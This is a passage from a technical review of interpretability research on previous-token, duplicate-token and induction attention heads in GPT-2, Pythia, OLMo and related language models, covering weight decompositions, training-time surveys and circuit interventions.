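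Adler and colleagues also list head 7 among the previous-token heads, which they describe as always attending one position back. But on repeated random tokens, they found that head 7 gives the previous token only 19% of its attention, and the three later heads in the same group give it between 18% and 33%. If the weight analysis is right, head 7's figure is low because random text rarely contains a pair like "sap" and "iens", which leaves only the general bias towards nearby tokens.

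### Which terms matter

Kamoda and colleagues then subtracted one term at a time from the scores, applied the softmax again, and used KL divergence to measure how much the attention pattern changed. The token–token, position–position, token-only and position-only terms all had relatively large effects, and the two mixed terms had smaller ones. The token-only term tends to be higher for rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1.

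They also compared the positional terms with the heads' actual attention at position 500 of web texts. Head 7's attention matched the prediction well, but head 1's did not. They attribute the difference to head 1's token–token scores, which range from about −47 to 127, while its position–position scores vary by only about 40 over most of the context.

If the mixed terms are small, the score is roughly one number for position plus another for content. The softmax turns this sum into a product, which Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes as

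$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{K_{ij}\; c(t_i, t_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} K_{il}\; c(t_i, t_l)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. The positional kernel $K$ is the attention the head would give each position if all the tokens were identical, and $c$ raises or lowers it according to content. In GPT-2's first layer, some kernels are local, some decay slowly over a long stretch, and some are nearly uniform. They tend to keep their shape as the current position changes, and they depend only weakly on the current token.

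The formula is approximate because LayerNorm's divisor depends on the token and the position together. The error is modest because token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.15, and the length of the position vectors changes slowly. On web text, the approximation typically misplaces about 5% of a head's attention. Gibson reports this figure for the six heads with slowly decaying kernels, so it is weaker evidence about the local heads, where a small error in position matters more.

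The kernels also help interpret the AUROC figures. Head 6, third on that list, is one of Gibson's slowly decaying heads. Its weights favour likely partners but spread attention over many positions, so it can't reliably pick out the adjacent word piece. Joining adjacent pieces requires both a preference for likely partners and a focus on the adjacent position, either in one head or in heads that work together.

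### From a helix to a previous-token head

GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads are in later layers, and they find their target less directly. Adam Yedidia showed in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that the 1,024 position vectors lie along a corkscrew-shaped curve when plotted in their three main directions. This shape should suit fixed offsets, because a single rotation can turn any position's query towards the position $k$ tokens earlier, as in the RoPE constructions.

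In later work, Yedidia tested whether the heads use the curve this way by averaging the position vectors in blocks of ten, so that neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head that looked up the exact previous position would have failed. GPT-2's output hardly changed, and heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11, which Yedidia considers the main previous-token heads, kept attending to the previous token. The averaging had little effect on most heads in the first two layers, but it did affect 0.4 and 0.7. Kamoda and colleagues found matches between word pieces in both of these heads, and first-layer heads get position information only from the position vectors.

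The causal mask lets early heads with widely spread attention leave a signal of position in the residual stream, which is available to later heads. Yedidia isolated this signal by giving GPT-2 the same word 1,024 times and recording the residual stream at a later layer, where only position can explain any differences. The recorded vectors also form a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original helix, but it follows a different path. When Yedidia averaged these later vectors in blocks of ten just before head 2.2, the head's attention pattern broke down.

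Head 2.2 can cope with slow changes in position because of how it uses the second helix. Suppose positions lie on a circle and turn by $\theta$ radians per token. A query that points straight at position $t$ gives position $j$ a score proportional to $\cos\theta(j-t)$, so the target outscores its neighbours by only about $\theta^2/2$. A query at right angles to that, along the curve, gives $\sin\theta(j-t)$, which grows by about $\theta$ with every step forward. If $\theta$ is 0.01, the first difference is 0.00005 and the second is 0.01, or 200 times larger. Content and other information leak into the same dimensions of the residual stream and would easily obscure a difference of 0.00005.

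Head 2.2 uses the second approach. Its scores rise towards later positions, and the mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would therefore score highest, but the head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one. The previous token is then the most recent one without this penalty. Singh and colleagues' RoPE head used much the same shortcut at offset one.

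As expected, this shortcut fails when a word occurs twice in a row. It is also imprecise, since Head 3.3 gives the previous token only about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined.

Head 4.11 gives it about a hundred times as much. Its raw scores show no penalty on the current token and a clear peak one token back. Averaging the positional vectors just before this head did little to disrupt it. But blocking attention to the previous token at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3 disrupted it at those positions, even though the original position vectors were intact. Yedidia concludes that 4.11 combines signals from at least six rougher heads in layers 1 to 3. It could do this through Q-composition. If the earlier heads have already copied a trace of the previous token to the current position, 4.11 can use that trace to form a query that matches the previous token.

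Much of this evidence consists of attention maps for individual texts, which are more useful for finding a mechanism than for measuring how often it operates. Still, the cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 small seems to depend on several heads with blurred patterns, so a clean pattern does not prove that a head attends to the previous token without help from other heads.

### A head that looks two back

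Farrell's *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares the effects of position and content on the same head in a smaller model, a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads. The model's position vectors also form a helix, according to *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*. Farrell ran the model on random tokens three times, with position vectors only, with token vectors only, and with both.

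With only position information, the model's previous-token head puts essentially all its attention on the previous token, and with only token identity, it puts all of it on the special marker at the start of the text. With both, it splits most of its attention between the two, and the current token and the token two back get about 7% each.

Mixing in the token vectors therefore blunts the positional peak as well as adding a preference for the marker. Farrell describes this as smoothing. LayerNorm is a likely cause. If a token vector is perpendicular to the position vector and equally long, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the position vector alone. LayerNorm divides out this extra length on both the query and the key side, which halves the positional part of the score. The target's lead of 10 over a neighbouring token becomes 5, and the neighbour's attention relative to the target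 rises about 150-fold, from 0.005% to 0.7%.

Another head in the same layer attends most strongly two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues had seen no heads of this kind in their own small models, so fixed offsets above one do occur, but this one is far from exact:

| Look-back-two head, positions only | Attention |
|---|---|
| Three back | about 10% |
| Two back | about 59% |
| Previous token | 28% |

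Adding the token vectors spreads the peak out further, so the head computes something like a weighted average of the last five or so tokens. It still attends most strongly at one distance, but a later layer could not reliably identify the token two places back from its output.

Farrell also found that, based on position alone, the previous-token head can't look back from the second position to the first. When a pair A B came just after the start marker and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 5.5%. When the text began with A instead of the marker, the probability was about 7 in a million. Farrell doesn't treat the missing look-back as a full explanation, since the content that the head copies from the first position could also contribute. In training, the model probably always saw a marker in the first position.

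### What the heads write

The six terms, the kernels and the helix all concern where a head attends. In GPT-2, a head can also copy positional information from the tokens it attends to.

Adler and colleagues compared each output of a head with the head's average output for the same current token. Any difference from that average must come from the context or the position. In heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7, a smooth function of position explained 90–99% of this variation, and a fixed linear transformation of GPT-2's position vectors explained 61–67%.

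Head 1.2 is the most relevant here because its attention looks local. Its median target is one token back, with a standard deviation of two tokens, so it would look like a rough previous-token head on an attention map. But 67% of the variation in its output follows the absolute position vector, whereas an output that encoded the distance to its target would be nearly constant along the text. The head therefore adds each token's approximate position in the text, and it may also pass on information about the preceding word.

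Heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7 write the *current* position into their output. They attend mainly to the start marker, whose value vector is always the same, and record the position by varying how much of that vector they add. A linear function of the current position vector predicts the amount of attention to the marker with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.996. This evidence is in the paper's appendix, and for these three heads it contradicts the main text, which says that all five heads move the position of the token they attend to. For head 1.2, the two readings are hard to separate because its target is usually only a token or two away, a small difference over a range of nearly 200 positions.

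Between 81% and 99.8% of the variation in what the heads write about position lies outside the ten main directions of the original position vectors, so the heads aren't simply amplifying the vectors already in the stream. To test whether the model uses this second copy of the positional information, the team removed 20 dimensions of it from the five heads' outputs and left the original vectors alone. The model's average loss rose by 0.0117 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token about 1% less probability. Removing the same dimensions from layer-1 heads that don't write this information raised the loss by 0.0003 nats.

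The heads whose attention patterns changed most were in layer 2, where Yedidia found early previous-token heads reading a modified position code. These tags may be part of what those heads read, though neither analysis tested the link. Loss rose most on numbers, by 0.028 nats, and didn't rise on continuations of words split into pieces. The tags seem to help the model keep track of sequences but not join word pieces.

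The same survey found no such group of early heads in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that uses RoPE. This is expected, because the model's values carry no position vectors.

### Why later layers are harder

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It covers one layer of one small model, and it depends on learned position vectors that are added to the token vectors. Recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias in their linear layers, so they have no counterpart to the two terms that depend only on the earlier token or position. The method also doesn't explain how GPT-2 turns off detokenization for single-token words, which don't need their neighbours but are still subject to the bias towards nearby tokens.

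Even one layer up, an attention score has many more terms to analyze. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) explains that the input to any layer is the sum of everything that earlier components have written. If that input has $N$ components, the score splits into $N^2$ comparisons plus $N$ terms that involve only the key. The first layer's input has two components, which gives six terms. GPT-2 small has twelve heads and one feed-forward network per layer, so a head in the second layer has 15 components in its input and 240 terms in its score. For head 4.11, the figures are 54 and 2,970.

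Most of those terms also depend on the text, because the earlier heads' outputs vary with what they attended to. The weights alone therefore don't determine these terms, and computing them requires running the model. LayerNorm adds a further complication because its divisor depends on all the components at once. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked words, avoids this problem by converting trained models to versions without LayerNorm. The scores of an induction head then split cleanly into contributions from pairs of earlier components. However, the results describe the converted models rather than the originals.

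General-purpose tools have had mixed success with the QK circuit. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest input and output directions, often gives readable results for other weights. However, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) notes an earlier report that it fails on the query–key product. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) find small subspaces in which queries and keys match on an interpretable feature, such as a semantic category. They still say the field is short of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

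RoPE also makes the weights harder to interpret, even in the first layer. Its rotations apply to content and position together, so a head's preference between two tokens can change with their distance from the query. Gibson gives the extreme example of a head that could, in principle, act as a duplicate-token head for keys at even positions and as an induction head for keys at odd ones. A preliminary look at Pythia, a family of open research models that use RoPE, did not rule this out.

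## Surveys of trained models: how often, where and when the heads appear

The weight readings above cover a few heads in GPT-2 small and a two-layer toy model. Another training run might have produced different heads, or the same heads elsewhere in the model. Surveys check this by scoring every head in several models with the same attention measure, but they record only where each head attends.

### When they appear

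The Pythia models include checkpoints saved during training, and some sizes have several versions trained from different random seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of 36 training runs. At 16 checkpoints, Trott computed every head's previous-token score on sentences from ten English stories. The baseline is higher than in the random-token test because the sentences are short. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 14% on a 20-token sentence.

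Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each run. At all four sizes, its score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the full training run. A single smooth curve with the training step as its only input fit the scores across all runs and checkpoints with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The score trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

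The choice of checkpoints makes these figures look somewhat better than they should. Eleven of the 16 come before step 1,000, when little has formed, and the listed checkpoints then jump to step 50,000. Almost any curve that is low early and high late would fit these data well. The agreement on the onset is more informative, because the fitted curve places it between steps 512 and 2,000 for models that differ almost thirtyfold in size.

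Differences between sizes were small: in larger models the onset came slightly earlier, the rise was steeper and the peak was higher. The higher peak may simply reflect the number of heads. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 160M has 144, and the best of 384 will tend to score higher than the best of 144 even if the typical head is no better.

In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. This matches Trott's onset for previous-token heads, as expected if induction depends on them, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which kind of head emerged first.

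Tigges and colleagues also found that heads can change function during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began copying names into the prediction at about 4 billion training tokens, then abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept solving the task by the same sequence of steps. A list of heads made at the end of training may therefore miss heads that had the same function earlier.

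The main evidence for larger models comes from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), which studies Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (7 billion parameters, about 1 billion used per token). In all three, the previous-token and induction heads that Xu tracked passed a fixed threshold within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

Those percentages are hard to compare because the training runs range from 300 billion to 5.1 trillion tokens. For Pythia 1B, 2.1% is the checkpoint at 6.3 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion, so the heads could have appeared at 2 billion, as in Trott's smaller models. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and its heads could have formed well before then. Xu also had only one training run of each model.

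The first previous-token head may also appear long before the rest. Xu recorded when each model first had 30 heads that passed a looser threshold for previous-token attention. Pythia 1B had them by about 6 billion tokens and OLMoE by its first checkpoint, but OLMo 1B took 117 billion tokens, or 3.8% of its training. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), found a similar spread in a 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2. It dated each head by when the head's output began to vary widely across test sequences. Five induction heads reached that point between steps 800 and 1,000, and nine previous-token heads reached it between steps 800 and 4,600. Induction heads can evidently form before all the previous-token heads have, and the late ones may serve some other purpose.

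### Where they appear

The heads' location was much less consistent across seeds than their timing, and Trott concludes that only the timing is systematic. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, and average attention to the previous token fell with depth, but the heads did not consistently appear in any one layer.

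Even the weak pattern in location depends on the measure. Trott repeated the analysis with a different score, which divides attention to the previous token by attention to the current one. The timing results held up, but the location results did not.

Part of the disagreement about location is unavoidable. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change what the model computes, so there is no reason for head 3.2 in one run to match head 3.2 in another. Layers are not interchangeable in this way, but an induction head can use a previous-token head from any earlier layer. Several layers would therefore do, and the random starting weights may determine which one it forms in. Timing probably depends more on what the runs share, such as the training data and the learning rate. Trott's data fit this explanation but don't test it.

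Across model families, the strongest previous-token heads are even more scattered. Xu found them in layer 3 of Pythia 1B, layer 8 of OLMoE and layer 11 of OLMo 1B, which has 16 layers. Five of the twelve heads the paper names (the top four in each model) are in layers after layer 3, although Xu describes previous-token heads as concentrated in layers 0 to 3.

OLMo and OLMoE also have strong previous-token heads in layer 0, while the ten strongest in GPT-2 small are all in layers 2 to 6. Position encoding may explain part of this difference. With RoPE, a layer 0 head can compare distances directly, whereas GPT-2's heads 2.2 and 4.11 rely on signals from earlier layers. But position encoding can't explain all of it, because Pythia also uses RoPE and its strongest previous-token heads are not in layer 0.

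One study looked at a newer design. In multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, all the heads in a layer build their keys and values from one small shared vector, and a separate set of rotated numbers carries position. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters and scored its 192 heads on short children's stories. They report that previous-token heads form in layers 1 to 5. However, their own table of the strongest heads has one in layer 10:

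| Head | Attention to the previous token |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | 97% |
| 10.6 | 95% |
| 2.2 | 95% |

All five detected induction heads are in layer 12, so even the head in layer 10 is early enough to provide input to them. Only 16 of the 64 numbers in each key carry position, making eight rotating pairs, which is apparently enough for a nearly pure previous-token head. The study provides little evidence on whether this design changes where the heads form, since it has one model, one seed and no matching model with ordinary attention.

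### How many there are

To count heads by type, Xu used artificial sequences of 256 tokens that contain a pair A B and end with a second A. From that last token, Xu measured each head's attention to six targets: the previous token, the earlier A, the B after it, the first token in the sequence, the current token, and the average of the tokens two to five back. Xu divided each figure by a baseline to get a ratio called selectivity, then assigned each head to the class with its highest ratio if that ratio was above 30.

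In three smaller models, Xu applied this to the roughly one-fifth of heads whose output had varied most during training.

| Class | GPT-2-style, 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 30 of 144 | 30 of 144 | 80 of 384 |
| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Current token | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 | 15 |

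Previous-token heads make up about 6% of all heads in each model. The labels are fairly reliable. When Xu repeated the test at five different positions in the GPT-2-style model, seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their label.

Xu also concludes that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. The figure varies so little largely because Xu examined only the top 21% of heads in each model and could classify most of them, so the share had to be a little below 21%.

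A more serious problem is that some of the selectivity figures exceed the maximum the paper's formula allows. The formula divides a head's attention to the target by $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the ratio can't exceed 255, but the paper reports 23,634 for a head in Pythia 410M, 27,776 for one in the GPT-2-style model and 81,792 for one in Pythia 160M.

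A worked example elsewhere in the paper suggests what happened. A head there gives its target 26.8% of its attention, gives other positions about 0.3% each, and receives a ratio of 95. The divisor in that case must be the head's own average attention to other positions. If Xu calculated all the ratios this way, then for a head that gives the previous token a share $a$ of its attention,

$$\text{selectivity} \approx \frac{a}{(1-a)/255}$$

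and the three extreme values correspond to 98.9%, 99.1% and 99.7%. These are very pure heads, but the ratio exaggerates the differences between them. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten, although the head copies almost the same thing in both cases.

The distinction matters because Xu claims that every model has exactly one extreme previous-token head, and suggests that this reflects a regularity of the architecture. The paper's figures for the three larger models, converted in the same way, tell a different story:

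| Model | Heads with selectivity of 100 or more | Strongest heads, with implied attention to the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 of 128 | 3.5 (over 99.9%), 6.3 (over 99.9%), 3.6 (75%), 1.3 (59%) |
| OLMo 1B | 9 of 256 | 11.10 (98%), 0.5 (72%), 1.2 (66%), 0.6 (48%) |
| OLMoE | 8 of 256 | 8.10 (95%), 0.1 (90%), 6.6 (89%), 8.13 (70%) |

Pythia 1B has two nearly perfect previous-token heads, and OLMoE has three at around 90% or above, so "one head per model" is not a general rule. OLMo 1B does have a single head well ahead of the others. The same may be true of the three smaller models, but Xu doesn't give the second-highest value for any of them, and each was trained only once. It is safer to say that all six models have at least one head that attends almost entirely to the previous token, and several that attend to it only partly.

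Clark and colleagues found four previous-token heads in BERT using a 50% threshold. After the conversion, the same threshold gives three in OLMo 1B and at least four each in Pythia 1B and OLMoE. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, but it gives no sign that the number of such heads grows in proportion to model size.

### Duplicate-token heads and longer offsets

Duplicate-token heads seem to be rarer than previous-token heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, rescored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 128 sequences of repeated random tokens and found three duplicate-token heads and ten previous-token heads.

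The number ten comes from their procedure, which labelled the ten highest scorers. Their published scores allow a fairer comparison, with the same minimum for both types:

| Minimum score | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 |
| 30% | at least 10 | 2 |

When the minimum score for counting a head is high, the two types are about equally common. Previous-token heads are more numerous only when the minimum is lower, because many heads attend to the previous token part of the time. Head 4.11 has a previous-token score of 99%, and the next nine heads score between 33% and 53%. Almost no heads have intermediate duplicate-token scores. Heads 0.5 and 3.0 score 70% and 66%, head 0.1 scores 13%, and no other head reaches 5%.

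Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced head 0.10, one of Wang and colleagues' duplicate-token heads, with 0.5. This is only weak evidence against the original label, because 0.10 responds mainly to repeated names, which a test on random tokens doesn't include.

The scores also show where such heads attend when a token has no earlier copy. Head 0.5 gives the current token 64% of its attention on average. That is about what one would expect if it attends almost entirely to the current token in the first half of each sequence, where nothing has repeated yet, and moves 70% of its attention to the earlier copy in the second half. Head 0.1 seems to do the same but moves only 13%. Head 3.0 gives the current token just 16% on average, so it must attend elsewhere by default.

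This behaviour could cause Xu's counts to miss duplicate-token heads. Xu's screen had a duplicate-token class, but none of the 30 heads examined in either of the two smallest models fell into it. A head like 0.1, which still attends mostly to the current token when a copy is available, would count as a current-token head. Duplicate-token heads may therefore be rare, or the screen may classify the weaker ones as another type. Tigges and colleagues found a real difference between model sizes in the task of picking the right name. The circuit that Pythia 160M uses for this task has no duplicate-token heads, while those of larger Pythia models do.

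Xu names three duplicate-token heads in OLMoE but doesn't give a total. Head 3.15 had the duplicate-token pattern at every checkpoint. Heads 6.1 and 7.15 started out as the two strongest induction heads, then lost the induction pattern and became duplicate-token heads. An induction head would change in this way if it stopped using the previous-token tag, but Xu doesn't test whether this happened.

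There is less evidence about offsets larger than one. Trott scored only attention to the previous token, and that was also the only fixed offset S and colleagues scored. Xu has a class for attention to the tokens two to five back, but it doesn't distinguish between those offsets. Still, it would include any head that attended only to the token two back, and none of the 30 heads examined in each of the two smallest models fell into it. Pure offset-two heads are therefore probably uncommon in models of that size.

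None of these surveys counts duplicate-token heads, or heads with longer fixed offsets, in any model with 7 billion or more parameters. OLMoE reaches that size only if one includes the parameters it doesn't use for a given token. Barbero and colleagues identified individual positional heads in Gemma 7B but didn't count them.

### What attention patterns leave open

Trott acknowledges that a previous-token score describes a head's attention, not its role in the model's predictions. In OLMo 1B, the head with the highest previous-token score is in layer 11, but two of the three main induction heads are in layers 2 and 4. Information only moves forward through the layers, so those two can't use its output. They presumably rely on heads in layers 0 and 1, which give the previous token about half to three quarters of their attention. Ranking heads by score would therefore put the layer-11 head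 above the ones these two induction heads probably need.

The rankings also depend on the text. Head 2.2 in GPT-2 small had one of the two highest previous-token scores in Wang and colleagues' test, but it came fourth when Yamagiwa and colleagues drew random tokens from a smaller set of more common tokens. Yedidia counted head 3.3 among the model's main previous-token heads after looking at individual texts, but it is not in Yamagiwa and colleagues' top ten.

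Attention patterns also don't show which later heads read a head's output. Yamagiwa and colleagues approach this question through the weights. Each head writes its output into a 64-dimensional part of GPT-2's residual stream, and each later head reads its keys from another such part. Their projection kernel measures how much the two overlap:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ compare the two parts direction by direction, starting with the closest pair of directions. The kernel is 64 if the parts coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Unlike the older measure from Elhage and colleagues, the kernel ignores how strongly each direction is weighted, so a few large weights can't dominate the result.

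By this measure, heads 4.11 and 5.6 both overlap strongly with the keys of induction heads. Head 4.11 gives the previous token 99% of its attention, but 5.6 gives it only 42%, so a head with a mixed pattern can still have a strong connection. So can a head that mostly attends elsewhere, such as 4.7, which attends mainly to the current token or the first one and overlaps with the keys of many later heads. The kernel shows which outputs a later head can read, but testing whether the model's predictions depend on them requires an intervention, such as the ablations that Xu ran on the three larger models.

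## Interventions on duplicate-token heads

Wang and colleagues named duplicate-token heads in a study in which they changed the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small to trace how the model completes one type of English sentence. Much of the later work on these heads starts from the circuit found in that study.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The standard example of indirect object identification is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to making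 "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the model does something similar in four steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream.
2. At the same position, induction heads add a similar signal by a longer route. With the help of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, they attend to "went", the word after the first "John".
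3. At the final "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) give about half of their attention to the second "John" and copy the signal from there.
4. Also at "to", three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) look back at the names and copy one into the prediction. The inhibition heads' signal enters their queries and steers them away from "John", so they give "Mary" 59% of their attention.

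The other heads in the circuit either counteract the name movers or substitute for them. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over much of the copying.

### Path patching

Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 3.0 and the model stops predicting "Mary". The head might have acted on the prediction directly, or through any of the dozens of heads in later layers. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one link at a time. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to", so that no name repeats. To test the link from head 3.0 to the inhibition heads' values, a researcher takes three steps:

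1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give head 3.0 its output from the sentence without a repeat. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and record the values that the inhibition heads would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, insert only the recorded values, and let everything after the inhibition heads respond normally.

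Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, so any change in the prediction comes from the link under test. The feed-forward layers between the two heads still recompute, so a "direct" effect of head 0.1 may pass through their neurons.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction with this method, finding first the name movers and then the inhibition heads, which act on the name movers' queries. The inhibition heads' values depended on duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. They found head 0.10 only when they tested the inhibition heads' keys, so it seems to help these heads find the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also acted through the keys, but there they worked against the correct answer.

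To test the circuit as a whole, the team kept its 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences that have three unrelated names. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. They then removed duplicate-token heads from the circuit in the same way:

| Duplicate-token heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All three | 3.10 |
| 0.1 only | 1.90 |
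| 0.10 only | 1.66 |
| 3.0 only | 1.05 |
| None | 0.60 |

The circuit loses four fifths of its performance without these heads, even though the induction heads are still in place. Restoring the heads one at a time adds 1.30, 1.06 and 0.45, for a sum of 2.81. Restoring all three together adds a similar amount, 2.50, so they mostly contribute separate parts of the effect.

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on repeated random tokens. There, head 3.0 scores far above 0.1, and head 0.10, which responds mainly to names, fails the test. Head 0.5 has the highest score in Yamagiwa and colleagues' test but isn't in the circuit. The two rankings may differ partly because 0.1 and 0.10 are in the first layer, so head 3.0 and the induction heads can also use their output.

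These measurements apply to the circuit, which is not a complete account of the model. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. One of those sets included head 3.0.

### A flag or a pointer

The signal at the second "John" could indicate either that the name has occurred before or where it occurred. To test which, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the run on the original sentence. Some alterations changed which name repeated, others changed whether its earlier copy came first or second, and the rest changed both.

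| Repeated name in the signal | Correct position | Other name's position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the wrong position, the model gives "John" the higher logit even when the signal contains the right name. If $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the other, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the logit difference is roughly $2.31p + 0.99t$, so position affects it more than twice as much as the name does.

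The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with the wrong position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as changing the inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place lowered it less than 8% as much. The inhibition heads presumably read the name from the second "John" itself, since they attend to it.

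Wang and colleagues suspect that the pointer gives the distance between the two copies rather than an absolute position. Substituting signals from sentences with a longer opening, which moves all the names further along, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). But a longer opening keeps the names in the same order, so a pointer that only distinguished the first name from the second would give the same result.

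Some evidence supports a pointer based on order. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each head's weights into 64 components, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one. They replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's write direction. Moving the output one way along that direction made name mover 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which names were used.

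Merullo and colleagues also looked in the weights for the link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9. They used a composition score from Elhage and colleagues, which compares the size of a product of two matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{later}}\, W_{\text{earlier}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{later}} \rVert \; \lVert W_{\text{earlier}} \rVert}$$

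The score was mostly noise for whole heads, and pairs known to communicate scored no higher than random pairs. It was much clearer for single components, where it is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction one component writes and the direction the other reads. Two of head 3.0's 64 components scored far higher than the rest with one component of head 7.9.

On long sequences of random tokens, the output along these two directions separates repeated tokens from new ones well, as a flag would. Merullo and colleagues then added vectors from the plane spanned by these directions to the residual stream at "Mary" or at the first "John", just before the inhibition heads. By changing the amount, they could control which name the name mover avoided. The same procedure with random heads had no such effect. Later heads clearly respond to these directions, but the experiment differs from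 normal operation because head 3.0 usually writes its signal at the *second* "John". The plane also has two dimensions, so it could hold both a flag and a position, and the tests don't rule this out.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found a similar link with a different method. Their method learns weight components that are active only on some tokens, and they gave it no labels from the known circuit. One component it learned in head 3.0 responds to repeated names and feeds inhibition head 8.6.

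The pointer can distinguish only a limited number of items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list several objects to buy and then repeat all but one in a different order, so that the model has to supply the missing object. They could direct the name mover to individual items by adjusting three inhibition components together. Each position in the list had its own region of settings, but with nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up. Choosing the settings to match the correct answer's position raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%, which shows that later heads can use a better pointer than the model normally produces.

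### Copying instead of avoiding

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studies a task in which a repeated word marks the item to copy from, rather than the name to avoid as in the sentence about Mary and John. The experiments use GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and solves the name task with the same kinds of heads as the smaller model. In the new task, called Colored Objects, a prompt begins with a solved example about other objects. It then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is.

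Duplicate-token head 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 connect the second "pencil" to the first. "Content gatherer" heads then carry information about the question to the final position, where the inhibition heads act in the name task. Mover heads use this information to attend to "blue" and copy it. When Merullo and colleagues prevented the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the level expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 49.9%.

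The team compared the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads that appeared on either list, 25 appeared on both. Nearly all the differences were in the heads that read the duplicate signal. The name task used three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, while the colour task used three content gatherers. Whether the signal leads the model to copy or avoid a token therefore depends on which heads read it.

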